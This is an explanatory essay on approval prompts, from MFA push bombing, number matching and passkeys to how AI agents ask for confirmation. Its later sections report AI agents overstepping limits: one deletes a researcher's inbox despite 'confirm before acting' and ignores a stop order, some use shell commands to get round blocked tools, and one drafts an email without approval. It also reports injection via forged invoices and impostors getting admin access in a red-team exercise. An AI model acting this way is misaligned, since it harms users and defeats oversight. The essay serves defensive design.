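Before looking at the request, the odds that it is harmful are *b* to (1 − *b*). The evidence multiplies those odds by *L*. The person should refuse when the odds of harm, multiplied by the cost of a wrong approval, exceed the cost of a wrong refusal. Rearranging gives the rule:

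refuse when *L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval).

Suppose a wrong refusal wastes one minute and a wrong approval costs ten hours, or 600 minutes.

| Base rate | Evidence needed to refuse (*L*) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 167 |

If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, the person should refuse unless something about the request is reassuring. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the person should approve despite the unfamiliar location. Someone who approves a slightly odd request may therefore have noticed the oddity and weighed it correctly. When harmful requests are rare and look much like legitimate ones, someone who follows the rule will approve close to 100% of requests.

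The rule also explains why timing helps attackers. If an account's owner is not logging in, an unexpected request is far more likely to come from an attacker than from a forgotten program, so *L* is very large and the owner should clearly refuse. If the request arrives during a real login and looks just like the expected one, *L* is close to 1, and the owner has almost no evidence beyond the base rate, which favours approval.

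When people judge whether a login request is legitimate, they can easily rely on the long-run base rate instead of the current one. Someone may have received 2,000 legitimate requests over several years and then 20 in one night. During a push-bombing attack, nearly every request is hostile, so the long-run average doesn't apply to the next one.

### The price of reading

Reading takes time too. Suppose that reading a request takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of the harmful ones, while approving without reading catches none. A false approval again costs ten hours, which is 36,000 seconds. The average time that reading saves per request is then

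*b* × 0.8 × 36,000 seconds.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, carefully reading a request saves an average of 29 seconds, which is more than the 20 seconds it takes. If one in 10,000 is harmful, reading saves an average of three seconds. The break-even point is one harmful request in 1,440. A person who carefully reads 10,000 requests at the lower rate will spend about 56 hours to save an expected eight hours.

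Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this kind of argument about security advice in general in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He imagined an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes a year per user, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than a second a day to follow would waste more time than the attack, even if it worked perfectly. Herley concluded that ignoring security advice is often sensible, and that experts wrongly treat users' time as if it had no value.

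This explains a lot of reflexive clicking without assuming that users are lazy or ignorant, or that they do any arithmetic. People who have never seen a harmful request tend to stop reading requests, and if harm is rare enough, they end up acting roughly as they would if they had done the calculation.

But the calculation depends on whose losses it counts. In Uber's case, a contractor made the decision but the company suffered the damage. Suppose an employee loses ten hours to a false approval and the employer loses the equivalent of 1,000. At one harmful request in 10,000, 20 seconds of reading saves the employee three seconds on average and saves the employer nearly five minutes. Skipping the text is then reasonable for the employee but against the employer's interest. Customers whose data the company holds may lose as well, and they have no say in the decision. Herley's argument convincingly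 explains what people do, but it justifies their choice only where they bear most of the loss themselves.

In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme (2011) argued that attention is scarce, and that every false alarm or needless prompt harms everyone else who might have needed that attention. A programmer can add an "Are you sure?" dialog with almost no effort, but it takes up users' time and may make them less willing to read a serious question from the next program.

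### Warnings that people heed

People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), used Firefox and Chrome data to observe more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't establish a trustworthy secure connection to a site. For Chrome's SSL warnings, the figure was 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), which quotes the study.

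Akhawe and Felt offered two explanations for that last figure: users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was showing them invalid ones. The share of users who continue doesn't show which is right, just as an approval rate doesn't show the catch rate. But the difference between malware and SSL warnings fits the signal-detection rule. A browser warns about malware when a site is on a list of known dangers, which is strong evidence. SSL warnings often appear on legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates, so a user who has clicked through several without harm has some reason to click through the next.

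Chrome's users continued past SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox's, a difference that is harder to attribute to the danger alone. The two browsers may attract different people and warn about slightly different things, but the design of the warnings probably contributed. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) reported in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* that better designs had since led more people to heed browser warnings, with room for further improvement.

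Unlike a browser warning, which appears only when software has found something wrong, most confirmation requests also appear when nothing is wrong. A push approval appears at every login, and a permission prompt may appear at every step an AI agent takes, so people can't infer danger from receiving one.

### What design can change

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that design can restore attention. The researchers paid people online to review games, one of which required a piece of software. The installation dialog named the software's publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, people installed the software almost as often from the impostor (61%) as from Microsoft (63%), even though the name was in full view.

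The researchers then tried several ways of drawing people's attention to the publisher's name. When people had to retype the name before they could install, only 32% accepted the impostor's software, while 60% still accepted Microsoft's. The improvement therefore came from people telling the two publishers apart, not from a general reluctance to install. Of the 31 people who retyped the impostor's name and installed anyway, 23 could pick it out of a list afterwards, so they had seen the warning sign and gone ahead. In earlier trials, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

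In another experiment, the researchers created a habit by asking 872 people to answer the same dialog repeatedly for up to five minutes. One line of text in it counted the dialogs they had dismissed. Partway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow on black raised this to at most 20%, although the same highlighting had worked fairly well on people seeing it for the first time. When the dialog made people wait, or do something with the line before they could continue, between 44% and 74% followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

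*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, compared people who had seen a dialog many times with people who had seen it less often. With a plain dialog, the share who responded to a change in its text fell to about a third with more repetition. Repetition made no difference with two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text. The tasks were artificial, nobody risked anything, and people irritated by the delays had an extra reason to look for a way out. But together with the student app store, these results show that frequent requests don't inevitably lead to inattention.

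Forcing people to pay attention takes time. One design required people to drag the mouse across the important text, which still added three or four seconds per dialog after they had practised. In the reading example, catching 80% of harmful requests was worth 29 seconds per request when one in 1,000 was harmful, so a four-second delay would be well worthwhile. When one in 10,000 was harmful, catching the same share was worth only three seconds. At that rate, a design that overcame habituation could take more of the user's time than preventing the attacks was worth to them, though an employer might still want it.

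Designers can therefore change how a request looks, whether the person takes in its important part, how long that takes and how clearly a harmful request differs from a good one. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, no redesign of the message will give a person reason to expect that the next one is. They will rightly approve almost everything, need strong evidence to refuse, and be tempted to stop examining each request early.

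Designers can raise the base rate by changing which requests reach the user. If software could settle nine out of ten harmless requests without approving any harmful ones, the base rate among the requests users see would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000, and 20 seconds of reading would be worth the user's time again.

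## Number matching, passkeys and what attackers did next

Companies can protect logins by sending fewer requests. They have also changed what the message shows and how the person answers, and in some cases have stopped asking the person to judge the request.

### More information in the message

The simplest change is to show the user more information. By 2022 Microsoft's push approvals could include the app someone was trying to open and the login's location, estimated from its network address. Weinert argued that knowing the location makes people less likely to approve a login by accident.

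An unfamiliar country in a login notification is strong evidence of an attack, but it helps only if the user reads it and the attacker is somewhere else. Prakash, Chua and colleagues point out in *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication* (2021) that place names are too coarse to separate two people in the same area, and that attackers can fake their location. Some notifications also gave latitude and longitude, which few people could check against their own position.

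They staged simultaneous logins by an attacker and 75 users, who included students, office workers and retired people. Only 5% questioned the extra notification, and most users approved both. Some thought a second notification was normal because slow mobile networks had sent them duplicates before. In the laboratory test by Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, a wrong location also failed to stop most of the attacks.

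Added context leaves the tap itself unchanged. Someone who ignores the location can still let the attacker in.

### Fewer requests, and a use for refusals

A system can also limit how many requests it sends. NIST recommends a reasonable limit on the rate of push notifications, or on the total since the last successful login. Such a limit would stop an attacker from sending a hundred requests in a night, but it would do less against the short attacks in Duo's data, where most of the people who accepted had received between one and five requests.

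A limit on approval requests can fail if the count returns to zero whenever the owner logs in, because an attacker who sends two requests a day may never reach a limit of five. If the limit is strict, an attacker could deliberately use it up and leave the owner unable to log in.

A refused request suggests that someone has stolen the password, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies to investigate it. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) also recommends training employees to report requests they don't recognise. Once the company changes the password, the attacker can't trigger any more requests with the old one.

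An unanswered login request is harder to interpret than a refusal, because people also leave their own logins unfinished. Prapty and Tsudik found that 4.35% of logins at Irvine failed because the user didn't complete the Duo step. At that rate, a company whose staff log in 2,000 times a day would see about 87 unanswered requests daily without any attack, and forcing a password change after each one would be a nuisance.

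Microsoft's system therefore combines two signals. According to Weinert, it raises an account's risk level when a login already looks risky, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar place, and nobody approves the request. The employee's company can set the system to require a new password at that point. This lets the system act on a refusal even if the employee doesn't report it, though it can miss an attacker whose login looks ordinary.

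### How number matching works

Number matching changes the answer the person has to give. Suppose an attacker has Maria's password and tries to log in as her.

1. The attacker enters the password on the login page.
2. The server generates a random number for this attempt, say 47, and displays it on the attacker's screen.
3. Maria's phone receives a request with an empty box for the number. The phone doesn't display 47.
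4. To approve, Maria has to type 47.
5. The server compares what she typed with the number it generated, and opens the session only if they match.

Maria can't complete the fourth step because the number is on a screen she can't see. Even if she is tired, annoyed or believes the request is genuine, tapping won't let the attacker in. CISA adds that every attempt generates a new number, so the attacker gains little by sending more requests.

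Number matching also helps when the attacker logs in at the same time as the real user. If Maria's own login screen shows 82 and she types that number into the attacker's request by mistake, the attacker's login fails. The number ties the request to the screen, which a plain push approval doesn't do.

Number matching is a stronger safeguard than asking people to pay attention. In the experiment where people had to retype a software publisher's name, they could copy the impostor's name from the dialog. A number-matching request doesn't show the number, so someone responding out of habit fails to approve it.

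The number has to be hard to guess, because a person desperate to stop the notifications might type any number. If they guess at random every time, the chance that at least one guess succeeds follows the same formula as for repeated push requests.

| What the person must enter | Chance that one guess succeeds | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One of three numbers on a list | 1 in 3 | over 99.9% |
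| One of eight directions | 1 in 8 | 93% |
| A two-digit number | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| A six-digit number | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

Most people would not guess 20 times, so these figures are upper limits, but they show why NIST rejects designs in which the user picks the right number from a short list. NIST now requires a code of at least six digits, while the one Weinert described in 2022 had two.

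The eight directions come from a design by Prakash and colleagues, in which the login page shows the user which way to drag a picture of a key on the phone. Other versions used coloured buttons, shapes, or a two-digit number typed on a shuffled keypad. In a study with 40 people, several of these versions were about as popular as a single tap and more popular than entering a PIN. The researchers tested whether people could follow the instructions and liked doing so, but didn't measure how many attacks the designs would stop.

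### The evidence for number matching

Microsoft has made the boldest claim for number matching. According to Weinert, then its director of identity security, number matching and added context "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies of live customer environments. Microsoft sells the product, and the statement gives no figures for customers, attacks or the length of the studies, and doesn't define a fatigue attack. Microsoft also tested the two features together, so the result can't show what each contributed.

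Still, the claim is plausible for the simplest attacks. An attacker who only sends requests and never contacts the user cannot pass on the number, so the attack works only if the user happens to guess it. For those attacks, the design of number matching is better evidence than Microsoft's statement.

The closest independent experiment tested a weaker method, in which the phone also displays a code and the user only has to compare it with the code on the login screen and tap. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, asked 65 people to log in 24 times each. The two codes differed in half of the logins, which the participants should have refused.

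Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine logins and 49.6% of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes did no better than four-character codes, and it made little difference whether people logged in on a computer or on the phone. Only 41.5% said afterwards that they had always checked the code. They answered in about eight seconds on average, roughly as long as people at Irvine took to tap a plain notification, so comparing codes seems to have added little time.

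The accounts were pretend, and the researchers had told participants that they could deny anything suspicious. Half of the logins were attacks, far more than people meet in ordinary life. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of mismatches if attacks were as rare as they usually are. The experiment supports NIST's decision to stop accepting comparison, but it didn't measure how often people would type a number that an attacker gave them.

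Microsoft had offered number matching as an option since November 2021, ten months before the Uber breach, and by late September 2022 almost 10,000 organisations were using it daily. In May 2023 it began requiring number matching for everyone who used push notifications in its Authenticator app. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*, users couldn't opt out, and old versions of the app stopped working. Microsoft doesn't support number matching on smartwatches, so people who used to approve logins on their watches have to use their phones.

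CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure, for organisations that can't yet adopt methods that resist phishing, in which an impostor tricks someone into giving up their login details. SecurityWeek's summary of the agency's ranking puts passkeys and similar cryptographic methods first. Next are push approvals with number matching and one-time codes from an app or a small device, which resist push bombing but not phishing. Plain push approvals are open to push bombing and user error. CISA also warns that criminals can intercept codes sent by text message or phone call, either through weaknesses in the phone network or by getting a victim's number moved to another SIM card.

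### When the attacker supplies the number

With number matching, only the person who started the login is supposed to see the number. In an attack, that person is the attacker, who can read the number and pass it on to the victim.

One way around number matching is to phone the victim. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes criminals who pose as IT support and guide people through a fake login page while entering the stolen details on the real one. Okta, which sells login systems, points out that such a caller can ask the user to enter a particular number. The impostors who persuaded a Cisco employee to tap Approve in 2022 would only have needed to tell the employee the number as well.

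The other way is a fake site that relays the login. The victim types a password into the fake page, which passes it to the real site. The real site displays a number, the fake page copies it, and the victim types it into their phone. The victim does want to log in and has no reason to suspect the request. The same relay works against one-time codes. NIST explains that a code copied by hand is not tied to the session the person thinks they are using.

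A correct entry shows that the number got from the login screen to the phone, but not that the phone's owner was looking at that screen or at the genuine site.

Number matching makes attacks take more work. An attacker who used to send notifications to thousands of people now has to talk to each victim or build a convincing site. But criminals can buy help with both. According to Okta, callers and the kits they use are available as a service.

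### How a passkey removes the question

A passkey protects against the fake site by leaving the check to software. It relies on a pair of linked cryptographic keys.

1. When the user registers, their device creates the pair for that one site. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user.
2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge.
3. The browser tells the device the site's domain name, such as example.com, and the device looks for a private key that belongs to that name.
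4. The user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

On a fake site, the process fails at the third step. The user may mistake examp1e.com for example.com, but the browser gives the device the exact name, and the device has no key for it. The attacker therefore has no signature to relay. This is how a passkey prevents the kind of mistake people made with "Miicr0s0ft".

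NIST defines phishing resistance as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). A passkey user still has to touch a sensor or enter a PIN, but this only proves their presence, and they don't have to judge whether the site is genuine. Push bombing stops working because a stolen password no longer sends a request to the owner's phone. The user also can't read the private key out to a caller, because they never see it.

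Passkeys protect an account only if the account requires them. If it also accepts a push approval or a texted code when the passkey is unavailable, an attacker can claim the passkey is unavailable and use the weaker method. Many passkeys also sync between a person's devices through an online account, which makes that account a target, as the employee's Google account was in Cisco's breach.

More fundamentally, a passkey proves only that the person logging in holds a registered key, and somebody has to decide which keys to register.

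### The move to enrolment and help desks

Attackers registered a device as part of the 2022 attack on Cisco, and the tactic has since become much more common. Cisco Talos recorded 178% more fraudulent device registrations in 2025 than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*.

Administrators registered the device in 77% of the device compromises. Users registered it themselves in 12%, and another 5% began with a link. Cisco Talos attributed the increase largely to phone calls that tricked administrators into adding an attacker's device.

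The percentage increase doesn't show how many fraudulent registrations there were, and Talos's statements are hard to reconcile. In Cisco Talos's *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review*, its vice president Christopher Marshall said that attackers targeted registration by administrators at three times the rate of registration by users, but 77% is more than six times 12%. He may have been counting attempts instead of compromises. By either measure, attackers preferred to go through administrators.

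Attackers also targeted the systems that control logins across a company. Help Net Security reported that 30% of MFA spray attacks, which spread login attempts over many accounts, were aimed at identity and access management systems in 2025, up from 24% the year before. An attacker who gets into one of these systems may be able to change other people's roles and passwords, or the rules on when the company requires a second factor.

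Number matching and passkeys may not have caused this change, since administrators have always been valuable targets because they can open many accounts. But the differences between sectors suggest that attackers choose their method according to the defences they meet. Cisco Talos found that universities were poor targets for spray attacks, which it attributed to strong login pages, lockouts and limits on attempts, but were the most targeted sector for device compromise. Their students and staff constantly bring new devices, and the checks on those devices tend to be light.

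One strong check may add little protection when attackers have another way in. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting into an account through a push approval and a 3% chance of persuading the help desk to register a new phone. The company switches to passkeys and cuts the first chance to 0.1%, but an attacker who picks the easier route still succeeds 3% of the time. The overall risk has fallen by 40%, rather than 98%, and the company has to improve the help desk to reduce it much further.

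The help desk also has a harder decision to make than the account's owner, who at least knows whether they are trying to log in. An administrator who gets a call about a lost phone doesn't know who is calling. Nearly all such callers are genuine and in a hurry, and refusing one may leave a colleague unable to work. The administrator is therefore in the same position as anyone who handles many requests and almost never sees a harmful one.

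By 2026 criminals were using the move to passkeys as a pretext. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that, from April, phoned employees and told them they needed to register a new passkey. While the employee followed instructions on an imitation of Microsoft's registration page, the attacker tried to add a different passkey to the employee's real account. The story was believable because Microsoft had begun letting companies prompt their staff to register passkeys. If the attacker succeeded, Microsoft would email the employee about the new passkey, and the employee would be expecting that email.

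Okta had not seen this group take over Microsoft accounts directly, so its report is better evidence of what attackers were attempting than of how often they succeeded. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes another phishing kit that can also register the attacker's own passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes their password and the company ends all open sessions. Forcing password resets and making everyone log in again, as Uber did in 2022, would not remove such an attacker unless the company also found and deleted the extra passkey.

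Companies can protect registration in some of the same ways as logins. Bordjiba recommends restricting who can add a login method based on their network, device and existing methods, and notifying users of every change. Employees also need a way to check that a caller works for the help desk. Okta reports that some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are trying this with customers, who can open the company's app during a call to see whether they are speaking to a real representative.

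The strictest rule is to require an existing passkey before anyone can add another. A caller with a stolen password and a convincing story could not satisfy it, but neither could an employee who has lost every registered device. Someone at the company still has to decide whether the person asking for access is really that employee.

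## How AI agents ask people for confirmation

A login system only has to ask its users whether they are logging in. An AI agent can ask about anything it can do, from deleting a file to paying an invoice. It mostly asks either "May I do this?" or "Did you send this instruction?" A person can answer both questions with a yes or a no, but needs different knowledge to answer each one correctly.

### Judging an action and recognising an instruction

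When an agent asks "May I do this?", the user has to judge the agent's next step. In an ordinary example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user told Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. The script was harmless, but the user had to be able to read it to know that.

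The supposed sender of an instruction can answer "Did you send this?" by recalling their own actions. Suppose an agent in an accounts department receives an email in the finance director's name, ordering it to change a supplier's bank details. The agent asks the director, by some route other than her email, whether she sent the order. She knows the answer without understanding the payment software or checking the new account number, just as the owner of an account knows whether they are logging in.

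The director's answer only shows whether she gave the order. If a fraudster posing as the supplier had already fooled her, she would truthfully say yes and the money would go to the wrong account. People also forget giving an order, or let an assistant write in their name. But these are smaller problems than working out what an unfamiliar script will do.

### How products and protocols ask

Most commercial agents ask for approval as they work. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems did so. The systems differ in who writes the request, what triggers it and what happens if nobody answers.

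**Coding agents.** In Claude Code's manual mode, a confirmation prompt appears when the agent tries to edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network, with some exceptions. The software around the model, often called a harness, detects the attempt and opens the prompt, whether or not the model requested one. Auto mode, now the usual default, sends most of these decisions to a second model instead. According to Anthropic, a few prompts remain, for example when the agent first tries to read a file outside its working folders, or after the second model has blocked three actions in a row.

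*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) points out that the model writes both the command and the description that users see beside it. Programmers who build applications on Claude Code's software receive the details of each action and decide how to display them.

If the user doesn't answer, Claude Code pauses the session. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested for this waited with no time limit. When an agent runs with nobody to ask, Claude Code's manual mode denies the action unless the user has arranged another way to approve it.

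Claude Code can also send a copy of the prompt to a chat app on the user's phone. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, each prompt carries a five-letter code, and the user replies "yes" or "no" followed by that code. Claude Code accepts whichever answer arrives first, from the phone or the computer. Older versions cut the preview of the action to about 200 characters, so the phone might not show the end of a long command. Newer versions send each part of the preview in full if it is no longer than 3,500 characters, and only the beginning and end of longer parts.

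Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them to approve every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, did not let them set permissions or approve or refuse any action. It opened Gmail without asking, although this needed permission elsewhere in the product.

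They also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that action to "Needs approval". Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their instructions. Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from the outside, and the companies change them often, so the findings may already be out of date. Still, the findings show that a setting's name doesn't reliably indicate when a product will ask for approval.

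**The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. A program called a server offers the tools, and the user's application connects to it through a client. The server can request information from the user, and it writes the message the user sees. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server sent the request and to let the user decline or cancel.

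The July 2026 version of the standard no longer supports requests that servers start on their own, so a server can ask only while it is handling a client's request. But an agent that frequently calls the server still gives it many chances to ask.

The user's answer reaches the server as "accept", "decline" or "cancel". Closing the dialog counts as cancelling, so the server can distinguish a refusal from a missed message. If the user does nothing, the server may keep waiting, as it does in the Model Context Protocol toolkit for the Ruby programming language.

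These messages collect information, and the user's application has to handle approval of the agent's actions separately. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes the standard's November 2025 version, which told applications to get explicit consent before using any tool but stated that the protocol could not enforce this.

An agent working in the background may need approval when the user is away from their computer. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a company's software identify a user to a login provider, which then asks for approval on the user's phone. Fernandez and colleagues designed it for cases such as a bank clerk checking a customer's identity, and Auth0, which sells login systems, now offers it for AI agents.

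The software that starts a confirmation request also supplies its message. Auth0's *User authorization with CIBA* limits that message to 64 characters and the request's lifetime to five minutes, so not answering has the same effect as refusing.

*Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP*, a 2026 talk at the MCP Dev Summit developers' conference, describes a hypothetical hotel agent that finds a vacant suite and asks the guest to confirm an upgrade "for $75/night". A guest with four nights left has to work out that the upgrade would cost $300 in total. Auth0's rules for confirmation messages don't allow dollar signs.

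With a **signed payment mandate**, the person signs a record of what they authorise, and the payment system checks the signature before it moves any money. This resembles European rules for online payments. Kodathala and colleagues explain that those rules tie each approval code to the amount and the payee, require the payer to see both, and make the code invalid if either changes. They list Google's Agent Payments Protocol among the designs that bring this idea to agents.

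When an AI agent proposes a payment, the system asks a person to sign for it. Developers should take the text of the request from the payment itself, because if the person signed the agent's summary instead, the agent could misdescribe what it is buying. Without a signature, the payment doesn't go through. But a person can also sign in advance for a limited number of purchases, which then go ahead even if the person doesn't respond at the time.

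### Push logins and agent requests compared

Companies often describe an agent's approval step as a kind of multi-factor authentication. Both ask a person to approve a request and wait for the answer, but they differ in ways that affect how reliable the approval is.

| | Push login | Agent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can cause a request** | Anyone with the password | The agent's user, or anyone whose text influences the agent |
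| **How many arrive** | Usually one per login | Up to hundreds in a session |
| **What the person sees** | Two buttons, perhaps with an app and a location | A command, or a description that the model wrote |
| **What the person knows already** | Whether they are logging in | What task they set, but often not why this step is needed |
| **What a wrong yes releases** | Access to an account | One action, or permission for many |
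| **What silence does** | Keeps the account shut | Often leaves the work waiting |

An unexpected login request is a strong sign of an attack, but an agent constantly asks for permission during legitimate work, so an extra prompt is very weak evidence that something is wrong.

The number of prompts matters even when nobody is attacking. Reading 200 prompts carefully would take 67 minutes at the 20 seconds per prompt assumed earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of the 290 reports it examined partly to automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

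When a user ignores a login request, it expires and the attacker has to start again. But an agent's request with no time limit stays on the screen until the user deals with it, which may hold up the user's own work. Approving the request is the quickest way to get the agent moving.

Wrongly approving a single action may do less harm than letting an attacker into an account, but it can be harder to undo. Of the reports of damaged files with a known outcome, 40% described losses that the user could not recover. One approval can also cover more than one action. Codex's prompt for the "hello" script included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command. According to Michael and Roesner, users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened.

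The system may not carry out the action that the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight they could test for this, the action could be changed after approval. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to exactly the action that the system carries out. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in a chat can fail both conditions, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can write in the chat can answer it.

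### Misleading requests from an honest agent

An attacker can misuse an agent's confirmation requests without taking control of the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, and a forged invoice includes a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent takes the note as fact and asks, "Pay Harlow Paper £8,400 using its updated bank details?" The agent accurately repeats what it read, but the user sees the attacker's claim in the agent's words, with no sign of its source. Attackers at Cisco had to phone an employee to explain away the login requests, but text planted where an agent will read it can get the explanation included in the request itself.

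An agent that asks "Did you send this?" faces a similar problem if the reply comes from a stolen or imitated account. Kodathala and colleagues describe three cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents to look for weaknesses. In one, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to confirm it was genuine by messaging the owner's Discord account, which might itself have been hijacked. In another, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the outsider who had requested the reset. In the third, someone changed their display name to the owner's and opened a private conversation. The agent accepted them as the owner, deleted its own memory and settings files, and handed over administrative access.

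These agents were right to be cautious, but they asked in places where an attacker could answer. A confirmation is independent of a doubtful message only if it goes through a channel the message's sender doesn't control. In the earlier example, the agent should send the question to the director's registered phone, not to a number taken from the email.

The same weakness affects approvals sent to a chat app. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the connection can approve actions, and tells developers to check the sender's identity, not just which chat the message came from. That check stops other members of a group chat from approving actions, but it doesn't help if someone has stolen the user's chat account.

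An honest server can also issue a genuine request that reaches the wrong person. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation, Alice asks a server to connect to an outside service, then tricks Bob into opening the approval link the server creates for her. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account, but his approval gives Alice's session access to it. To prevent this, the protocol's rules require the server to check that the person who completes the approval is the one who started it, which closes the same gap that number matching closes in a push login.

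### Which login defences transfer

Some defences against push bombing carry over to agents more easily than others.

Limiting the number of requests would work in principle. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven frameworks, and none of them limited it within a single run. But developers would find the limit hard to set. Five requests an hour is plenty for a login, but a coding agent in manual mode might make that many in a few minutes of legitimate work.

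A refusal is also a less reliable warning sign for agents than for logins, because a user may refuse an agent's command just because it seems a clumsy way to do the job. When a user refuses a prompt from their phone, Claude Code blocks only that action, so the agent can still try something similar.

Some of the protection that passkeys give at login carries over to confirming an agent's actions. A passkey can show that the owner of a registered device answered, and its signature can cover the exact details of an action. But as Kodathala and colleagues note, the device signs those details without displaying them, so the person still relies on the page to show them accurately. Software can check a site's name against its records, but it has no similar way to check whether a user would want an action.

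#### Number matching

Number matching works for asking "Did you send this instruction?" as long as a person started the request from a screen that can show a number. Suppose the finance director has to enter changes to bank details on the company's website. The website shows her the number 470318 beside the change. The agent's system then sends a request to her registered phone, and she types in the number. If an attacker enters a change in her name, she gets the request but has no number to type.

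This check wouldn't work for the emailed order, because an email has no live session in which to show a number. To use it, the company would have to stop accepting such orders by email. Even then, an attacker could phone the director and read the number out, as attackers do with logins.

When the agent starts the action itself, there may be no other screen to display a number. The hotel guest wasn't using a computer when the suite became free. If the agent put a number in its message, the guest would only be copying it back into the reply.

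Claude Code's approval requests display a five-letter code that identifies which prompt the user is answering, so a reply meant for one prompt can't approve another. The codes never use the letter l, so there are 25⁵ of them, or about 9.8 million, which makes them harder to guess than a six-digit number. They resemble number matching, but because the request itself displays the code, a correct reply doesn't show that the user has seen the agent's screen or understood the action.

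A developer could instead show the number in the window where the user is working with the agent. Typing it on the phone would show that the request came from that session and that the person answering could see the window. This would help against requests from somebody else's agent, but not against the forged invoice, because the misled agent is running in the user's own session and would display a valid number.

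The phone standard has the same problem. Fernandez and colleagues intended the message to appear on both of the user's devices, preferably with a random value, so that the user could check that the two messages matched. NIST no longer accepts this compare-and-tap method for logins. The hotel agent's message replaces the random value with a description of the purchase, so the guest has nothing to compare and is deciding whether they want the purchase rather than checking that the session is theirs.

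The standard also has an optional defence against unwanted requests, a secret code that the user must give before the software can send one. The software must ask for the code each time and must not store it, so an agent working alone would have to contact the user for the code before it could send a request. The standard lets providers waive the code for software that already has a secure relationship with the user, and most agents would probably operate under that exception. The agent could then send requests at any time, and the user would be relying on it not to send misleading ones.

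### When the request never comes

All these defences depend on the agent asking for confirmation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

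Her instruction was part of the conversation, so it worked only if the model followed it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction. In 28 of them, the software had lost the instruction when it shortened a long session to fit the model's memory limit. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one missing from the session.

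In Claude Code's auto mode, if a user says "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block the action. But the model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the restriction can be lost when the software shortens the session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a rule to the settings, because the software itself enforces those rules.

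A rule in the harness also has to cover every way an agent could take the same action. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent could use shell commands to get around restrictions on its built-in tools, for example by deleting a file after the harness had blocked the delete tool. An inbox would be safer if the mail service required the owner's approval before deleting messages, because the agent would then have to ask however it tried to delete them.

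## How well people catch harmful requests from AI agents

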